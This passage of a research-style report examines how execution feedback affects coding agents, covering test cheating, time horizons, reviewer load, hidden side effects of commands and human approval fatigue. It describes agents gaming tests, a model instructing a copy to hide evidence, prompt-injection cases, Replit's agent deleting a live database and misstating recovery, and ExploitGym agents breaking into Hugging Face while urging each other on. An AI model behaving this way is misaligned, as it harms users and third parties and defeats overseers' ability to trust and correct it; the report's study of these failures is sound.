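Stricter instructions probably help less than the drop from 92% to 1% suggests. The loosest version told the model to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which contradicted each other, so a model that passed was still following half of its instructions. On repairs, stricter wording helped much less. The option to stop worked far better for the two OpenAI models, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks, but it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

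Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, since a model can't easily write code to fit a test it hasn't seen. But it also lowered honest success, because the model lost feedback. Letting the model read the tests but not change them avoided that loss. Read-only access mainly helped with models that cheated by editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1, and it couldn't stop a model from writing code like that in the mug example. ExecCritic, described earlier, applies a similar restriction by freezing a test before the repair begins.

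A second model can also look for cheating afterwards. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read the records of attempts in which agents had cheated. The models caught 86–89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42–65% on repairs, which involve more files and more plausible excuses. In one case, an agent asked to replace an outdated setting wrote code that still gave the old one priority, because the altered test required it. The agent described this as backward compatibility, and the model checking for cheating accepted the explanation.

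These measurements all come from finished models, and the effect of countermeasures during training is less clear. Ludwig and colleagues discarded any recording in which the larger model had changed a file that the task's tests used, so that their models wouldn't learn to do the same. They didn't measure how much difference this made.

Developers could also penalise a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions a plan to cheat, but the model may then learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. METR praised OpenAI for not doing this with GPT-5.6 Sol, and was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was obvious enough to detect. It would worry more about a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts by the model to instruct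 another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

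## Does execution feedback let agents work longer without people?

Execution feedback probably lets an agent finish longer tasks without help, because the agent can correct mistakes that a person would otherwise have to find. The best-known measurements of long tasks don't isolate this effect, because the agents in them can run code throughout. An agent's ability to finish a task alone also differs from its permission to do so, and from how much people let it do in practice. For example, the shop's developer might require an agent to ask before every command even if it could repair the whole cart unaided.

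*Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates capability, which benchmarks measure, from autonomy, which is how much an agent acts without its user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) grades autonomy by the user's role, from directing the work to only observing it. Execution feedback directly changes only capability. It also affects autonomy if people give more freedom to an agent that tests its own work.

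### Why small gains in reliability matter on long tasks

Suppose the shop's agent has to switch the site to a new payment provider, which takes 50 steps that must all be right. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, the chance is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. Feedback would produce this improvement if it let the agent find and repair three of every four mistakes, cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.5%.

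The same arithmetic gives the number of steps *n* that an agent with reliability *r* per step completes half the time:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *r*.

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without a mistake. Catching three-quarters of its mistakes raises the success rate per step to 99.5% and the length of the task to about 138 steps, four times as long. On a five-step task, the same improvement raises the chance of success only from 90% to 98%. This may be one reason why tests made so little difference to the small repairs that Lin and colleagues studied.

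In real tasks, an error in one step can cause errors in later steps. If the cart's quantities stay as text, the invoices and stock counts that the agent builds on them will also be wrong. A test right after the first step prevents all of those errors, so early feedback can help more than the calculation suggests. It can also help less if the agent makes the same mistakes in its tests as in its code.

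METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives another reason to doubt the simple model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If independent slips caused the failures, most of these tasks would have mixed results. Some tasks seem to need a skill that the model lacks and that an error message won't necessarily supply.

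### What a time horizon measures

To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

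METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The latest model in METR's log of updates, added in May 2026, is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Cheating can also make a horizon hard to measure, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

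The paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This fits the mechanism above, because an agent needs some sign of a mistake before it can adapt. But METR runs its agents in a loop with tools, so they can execute code throughout. The trend therefore shows that models have improved at long tasks with feedback available, but not how much shorter their horizons would be without it. Researchers could measure that difference by running one model on tasks of many lengths, with and without execution.

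METR's tasks also suit agents that can test their work, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, which would be very hard without running anything. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so a 16-hour horizon is weak evidence of how they would handle a request such as "make the checkout nicer", which has no agreed test.

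### Half a million lines with an existing test suite

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5, so this is a vendor's account of its own product. However, Willison (2026) found evidence that his own copy of Claude Code runs on the Rust version of Bun, as Sumner claims.

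The agents wrote the first draft without execution feedback. They had been interfering with each other's files, so Sumner banned most version-control commands, along with Rust's build tool and other slow commands. The agents translated 1,448 files by reading them, and two other agents reviewed every change, but none of the resulting code worked yet.

The agents then got feedback in stages. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness grouped and divided among the agents. Once the program could start, the agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed whatever failed. In the two days after the first run on the project's build servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new version when every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

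The existing tests mattered so much because they didn't depend on the new code. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions. On one Linux system, about 60,000 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. The expected results came from the old program, so an agent that misunderstood a function couldn't repeat the mistake in the tests. Agents writing a new product wouldn't have this advantage.

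The tests were only part of the reason this worked. The old code specified what each new function should do, and the reviewing agents caught faults that the compiler had accepted. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions, and one correction could change the behaviour of dozens of agents. For example, when he asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which reduced the error count without making the program work. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

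Even this test suite missed some faults. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed, in which something that worked in the old version broke in the new one. In one case, the code updated a list inside an assertion, which is a check that a condition holds. The Zig version ran the assertion in every build, but the Rust version ran it only in the developers' debugging builds, so the list was never updated in the builds that customers use.

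### Where people still step in

Most long tasks don't come with a finished test suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's research staff use coding agents. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would probably have taken a person 4–8 hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks, so agents completed fewer than half of all tasks in that range unaided, and possibly far fewer.

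Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the interventions as required. OpenAI's figure doesn't quite show that, because a researcher may step in to change the goal or save time. But OpenAI does say that agents still need significant steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks. The figure is compatible with METR's much longer time horizons, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions, so nobody has to decide partway through what the result should be.

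Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how many stops feedback could prevent. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons Claude Code stopped on its own.

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops (%) |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35 |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21 |
| To clarify a vague request | 13 |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12 |
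| To get approval before acting | 11 |

Better access to execution might prevent many of the stops in the second row, if the agent was asking the user for results it couldn't get itself. The other four reasons account for 71% of stops, and test output would seldom resolve those. For example, a test can show that two ways of storing a shop's customer addresses both work, but the owner still has to choose between them.

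### What people let agents do

The same study measured turns in Claude Code. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed.

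Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. It compares Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with its longest turns of about 42 minutes, but warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The gap may be small, because the horizon measures how long tasks take a person, and an agent working seven times as fast would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes.

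Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models and the product both changed during those months, so the improvement can't be credited to execution feedback alone.

Experienced Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

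That interpretation is plausible, but more interruptions don't prove closer attention. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while those who have turned approval off have to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't measure how many harmful actions users failed to stop. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with the tool from the start.

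*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside the company. It collected almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them from Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The longest turns again lasted almost an hour. Most of the supervision happened after the agent had stopped. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they pushed back afterwards by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Only 59.4% of agent-written code survived into the versions developers saved, so not all of the time agents spent working unattended was useful.

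How much an agent may do without approval can change even when the model stays the same. During Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that several plans now start in a mode that replaces this manual review and lets the agent work for longer stretches. It also reports that, among business customers, the mode is associated with about 25% more submitted code changes. An agent can also be more autonomous than its settings suggest if people approve its actions as a formality, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026).

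### More work for reviewers

An agent that needs less help while writing code can still create work for the people who check the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main code. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

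Some of this increase would have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI use had raised output by a factor of about 1.5. They couldn't randomise who used the tools, and the study doesn't separate the effect of execution feedback from that of the agents' other capabilities.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled. The table shows the percentage of pull requests that received each kind of review.

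| Kind of review | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| Automated AI review | 19 | 84 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 50 |

The company kept up mainly by sending more changes to automated reviewers, not by having people review faster. The typical reviewer wrote roughly three reviews with comments per month, about as many as before, and approved about twice as many changes without comment. Changes the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than comparable changes by the same developer.

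Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and any code that has become harder to maintain. A team that reads less of its code may also notice fewer faults, and so reverse fewer changes.

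## What can an agent's commands do that a code review will not show?

A code review shows which lines an agent changed in a project's files. It doesn't show what the agent's commands did elsewhere, such as deleting customer records, reading a password or sending data over the network. The text of a command often doesn't reveal these effects either, because a short, familiar command can run a long script that nobody has read. Public reports and a few well-documented incidents show that such effects can be serious, but not how often they occur.

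### What the code change leaves out

Reviewers usually read a diff, a list of the lines added and removed since an earlier version. Git produces it by comparing the files it tracks inside the project's folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that Git misses files outside that folder and any files inside it that developers have told it to ignore. Developers often make Git ignore files that contain passwords, to avoid publishing them by accident, so Git may miss changes to some of the most sensitive files.

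Comparing every file on the machine before and after an agent's commands run would still miss some effects. An agent can read a password from a file or send a request to another company's server without changing anything on the developer's disk.

Suppose the shop's agent repairs the cart by converting the quantities to numbers. The diff shows one changed line, and the reviewer correctly approves it. Testing the cart could still have deleted customers' orders or placed a new one, as the first section described. The table lists other harm the agent could have caused while making the repair.

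| What the agent did | Possible effect outside the diff |
|---|---|
| Installed a library for the tests | It replaced a version that another project needs |
| Read the settings file to find the database | The shop's secret payment key entered the agent's prompt |
| Stopped a program that was blocking the test site | Stock counts no longer update |

Real agents have done similar damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues describe one that corrupted a settings file while installing an extension, then deleted the file and the access tokens in it. Another, while trying to supply a missing file, removed all the programs the developer used to build software.

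Some effects of an agent's commands appear only after the review. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns about files that the shell runs whenever it starts and files of standing instructions that agents read. If an agent changes one of these files, the change can affect later sessions on unrelated projects.

### Why a command's text is a poor guide to its effect

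A person who approves the command `python3 setup.py` authorises Python to run whatever code the script contains. The command looks routine because many Python projects use a script with that name for installation.

In the *InterCode* notation from the first section, *s′* = *T*(*s*, *a*), the new state *s′* depends on both the command *a* and the current state *s*, which includes the script's contents and the installed libraries. An approval prompt shows only the command. The same command can be harmless in the morning and delete a database in the afternoon if someone, possibly the agent itself, has changed the script in between.

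Zhong, Liao and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs `cargo build`, the standard command for building a Rust program. If one of the project's libraries is malicious, its build script can copy the key that the developer uses to log in to other machines. The approval prompt would show only `cargo build`.

Longer commands can be hard to judge for the opposite reason, since a long script may make only a small change. In one case, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The script changed only that word, but the prompt also included an option to stop asking about that editing command in future, which would have allowed later edits as well.

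A single character can also change what a command does. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the shell treats an unquoted "~" as the name of that folder.

Many harnesses use rules to decide which commands may run without approval. These rules usually compare the command's text with a list of patterns, and several products have more than a hundred patterns. But many commands can delete a file, so a list of forbidden names will always be incomplete. NVIDIA says that a harness can inspect a command before it starts, but can't see or control the programs that the command launches. The operating system can see and control those programs, which is why sandboxes work at that level.

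Agents often miss these effects too. One agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. Zhong, Liao and colleagues therefore built a file system that lists the files each command changed and lets the agent undo the changes. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agents kept the changes because they seemed to fit the task, but the system still held them for the user to review. This was a small test by the system's designers, but it suggests that feedback about a command's effects can make an agent safer as well as more capable.

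### What 290 reports can and cannot establish

Before building that system, Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They found 205 in GitHub issues, where users report problems with software. The rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and a US government database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

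They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

Among the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved unwanted changes to files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project to system files, the user's other files or secrets. A reviewer reading the diff would not see the damage outside the project. Data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the user had recovered it.

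The causes overlap, so the percentages in this table add up to more than 100.

| Contributing cause | Reports | Share of 290 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | 75% | A rule judged a command by its text |
| Model | 168 | 58% | The agent deleted files it should have archived |
| User review | 105 | 36% | The user had turned approval off |

In 80 of the 105 reports involving user review, the agent acted without individual approval. In 31, the user had to judge an uninformative request, and the totals imply that six reports involved both. The researchers attribute much of this to the number of prompts and their lack of useful detail, so the 36% doesn't measure carelessness. The next section covers how well people judge such requests.

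In 28 reports, the harness had dropped the user's instruction from the prompt when it shortened a long conversation. A better model alone can't solve that problem, because the prompt no longer contains the instruction.

These reports can't show how often agents damage files, because the study has neither the total number of agent sessions nor a count of all the harmful ones. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a small mistake, which makes typical damage look worse than it is. Users discovered the damage immediately in 83% of the cases where the researchers knew the time of discovery, but this share is probably too high because people can't report damage they haven't noticed.

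The number of reports per product is not a reliable measure of risk either. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but the difference could come from how many people use each tool or where they post complaints. The study is more useful as a list of what can go wrong, though it covers only files and would leave out an agent deleting records in an online database.

### Instructions hidden in feedback

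An agent can also cause harm by following instructions that someone has planted in the material it reads, which is called prompt injection. Execution feedback can expose the agent to these instructions because command output enters the same prompt as the user's request. The model has to distinguish instructions from information, and it can get this wrong.

In the shop example, an attacker could place an order and write in the delivery note that anyone fixing the cart should send the settings file to a certain address. A test that fails on that order may print the whole record, and the agent would then receive the note alongside "expected 8, received 44". A server log or a web page could contain the same text.

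Telling the agent to ignore instructions in output wouldn't fully solve the problem, because legitimate output often contains instructions too. An error message may include an instruction to install a missing library, which the agent usually should do. The main purpose of giving the agent feedback is to let it act on the output.

NVIDIA considers this kind of injection the primary threat to coding agents. It says attackers can plant text in places such as project files, proposed code changes, Git histories and responses from outside tools. Prompt injection contributed to 21 of the 290 reports. In some of them, the agent leaked secrets or gave an attacker lasting access to the machine.

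The Japanese technology site @IT describes two further cases. In an attack on Nx, a tool for managing large code projects, malicious code directed agents on developers' machines to search for login keys, which then went to the attackers. In the second, the agent OpenClaw read an email with hidden instructions and sent out a private key.

The harm depends on both whether the agent follows the instruction and what it can access. An agent that can't read the payment key can't leak it, and one without network access can't easily send it anywhere.

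### A deleted database and a deleted environment

Some incidents happen because an agent makes a bad choice while doing its assigned work. In others, the agent exceeds its authorised scope to reach its goal. Separating the shop's test database from its live one prevents many accidents, but it protects less against an agent that will look for a way into the live database. The incidents at Replit and Amazon look more like bad choices, although there is limited evidence about the agents' reasons.

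In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, which provides online programming tools. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to his company, SaaStr, had repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters.

SaaStr says the main problem was the agent's direct access to live data. The company hadn't realised that the development and public versions of its application shared one database. It says that the agent "panicked" when database queries returned nothing, then ran destructive commands. The empty results were a form of execution feedback, which the agent seems to have misread and then acted on. But Fortune reports that the description of panic came from the agent's own answers when questioned, and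 a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statements about the damage.

A separate development database would have kept the agent's mistake out of the production database, whatever the reason for it. Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of the two databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the separation was still being tested at first and was planned for release to all users within weeks.

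The second incident involved Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, in December 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the set-up in which a service runs. The newspaper linked this to a 13-hour outage.

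Amazon disputes much of this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which shows customers their costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

The two accounts partly explain different things. The engineer's permissions explain why Kiro was able to cause the outage, but not why it chose deletion as the way to make the change. Amazon told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Narrower permissions would have contained the error, and a second person's approval might have, but a later review of the code could not have restored the service. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for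 access to live systems.

The accounts conflict on whether there was a second incident. The Decoder quotes a senior employee who described at least two outages and said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". Amazon calls the claim of a second incident entirely false, and no public record settles the matter.

### Agents that attacked another company

The clearest case of agents exceeding their authorised scope occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to attack a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a piece of text as proof. Agents broke out of the isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the production worker processes that run Hugging Face's live dataset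 service, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI gave three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, access to the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. These figures are approximate because the researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models to read the records.

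The attack on Hugging Face was deliberate, unlike the deletion of a home folder. Agents wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and took part anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

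Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but this 22% accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Relative to their number, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

The unsolved tasks probably also kept agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the exchange. The agents had no good way to abandon a hopeless task. An option to stop and flag the task might have helped, since it greatly reduced cheating by two OpenAI models in *ImpossibleBench*, described earlier.

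The messages also influenced what agents did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI found that agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents. This weakness resembles prompt injection, although no outside attacker had planted the message.

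The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that installed software and could reach the internet. They used it to get online, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Better isolation of the shared service could have contained the agents even if they still tried to cheat. OpenAI has since removed the service from that environment and now requires a separate virtual machine for each high-risk workload.

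Stopping the test earlier would also have prevented the attack. In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent exchange messages and use the internet without permission. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the software service. OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the break-in happened between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

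The incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do something similar. OpenAI had removed its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. In preliminary experiments, using the standard instructions and harness from Codex reduced the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its original level. Codex's automated reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

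OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company ran all these checks after it knew what to look for, and the outside researchers didn't assess its safeguards. An alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, which the staff on call had decided against in June.

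## Do people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them?

In the largest experiment so far, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command, and 86% approved it. The testers weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic was about to replace such prompts with an automated reviewer, so the exact figure may not apply to developers at work. But surveys and smaller experiments also suggest that people often approve an agent's requests without examining them closely. They seem to judge better when a request explains its consequences.

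### One dangerous prompt per tester

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in a test environment, answering approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a dangerous command instead of the real request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

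Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model that allows or blocks each action. The table gives the number of commands.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

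The gap is too large to be due to chance. With so many testers, the 95% interval for their catch rate is only about 12% to 16%.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). Perhaps the commands it allowed also looked less dangerous to people.

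Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' drop is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures don't track the same people over time. If the testers who clicked fastest were also the ones who reached 50 prompts, differences between testers would explain part of the drop. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous prompt would appear.

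### Do the results apply to real work?

Anthropic published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, which it did a week later. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the company chose what to compare and hasn't published the commands. It also gives no figures from this experiment for how often the testers or the automated reviewer blocked harmless commands. Without those figures, the catch rates don't show how useful either reviewer is, because refusing every request would catch every dangerous command.

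The test environment could have made people either more or less careful. The testers had no project of their own to lose, whereas the shop's owner has a strong reason to stop a command that would delete customers' orders. The testers may also have known too little about the project to notice an unusual request. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and a developer with a deadline may click through prompts even faster than the testers did.

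It isn't clear how much the testers knew about shell commands either. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces.

Even so, if developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them. I think the experiment is evidence that a long series of prompts is a weak defence, but it doesn't establish that working developers catch 13.6% of dangerous commands. Willison also accepts that an automated reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, though he points out that this one would still have let through 11% of the commands.

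### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't show this. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of requests. The rate also doesn't show whether the 3% that users rejected were the dangerous ones.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly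 as permissive. Prompting too often may therefore lead users to turn prompts off, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues also found in their reports of damaged files.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live database without a clear request, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

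These percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they can't show which mode causes less harm overall. Suppose users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. About six manual sessions (6.3% of 100) and seven auto mode sessions (2.4% of 300) would contain serious unintended harm. Auto mode would look much better among flagged sessions but slightly worse overall. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session.

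Users also chose their own mode, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. For example, someone changing a live payment system may prefer to approve each action, and Anthropic still recommends this for high-stakes changes to production systems. In some manual sessions, the user's rules may also have allowed the harmful command without a prompt. The comparison shows that manual approval doesn't prevent all serious harm, but it doesn't establish that auto mode caused the lower figure.

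### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Developers who check code carefully don't necessarily check commands carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved each of seven kinds of action without close review. The actions included reading secret files, running destructive commands and accessing the internet. Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

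The 61% figure may overstate how careless developers are. It includes anyone who often approves at least one of the seven kinds of action without a close look, which may be reasonable for a familiar request. The shares for individual actions were lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or outside tools. The survey also relies on what developers remember and are willing to report.

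Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues found that the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many requests they approve. They suggest that these developers may watch the agent and interrupt it instead of studying each request, as experienced Claude Code users seem to do.

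Developers who inspected diffs were more careful about some actions, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suspect that diffs help by giving people something concrete to check. This may also explain why developers generally pay more attention to code than to commands. They can read a finished code change and return to it later, but approving a command requires them to predict what it will do, often while they are busy with something else.

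*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied these decisions through 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). Most said they took more care when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges (77%), or when a request was unexpected (64%). They might not take this extra care with a familiar command that runs a destructive script.

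A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request would defeat the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what a person wants. If the shop's developer has approved 40 test runs, a harness might treat this as trust in the agent to run tests, when the developer may have stopped reading the requests.

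### Why asking more often can catch less

Someone who has approved 40 harmless requests in a row has learned that approval is almost always the right answer. Reading the next request takes time and probably won't uncover a problem. If attention falls with each request, every unnecessary one makes the person more likely to miss a dangerous command later.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a mathematical model of this effect. It is a simulation, not a study of people. The chance *r* that a person correctly judges a dangerous action depends on the number of requests *n* they have already reviewed and the number *C* they can review before tiring:

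*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

If *C* is 25, the person makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of accuracy with each additional request. After 50 requests they catch half of the dangerous actions, and after 65 they catch a fifth.

Turan applied this to 125 invented agent actions. With *C* at 25, asking the person about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about only the 64% that looked riskiest let 42% through. Asking about even fewer raised the share again, because more dangerous actions then ran without review.

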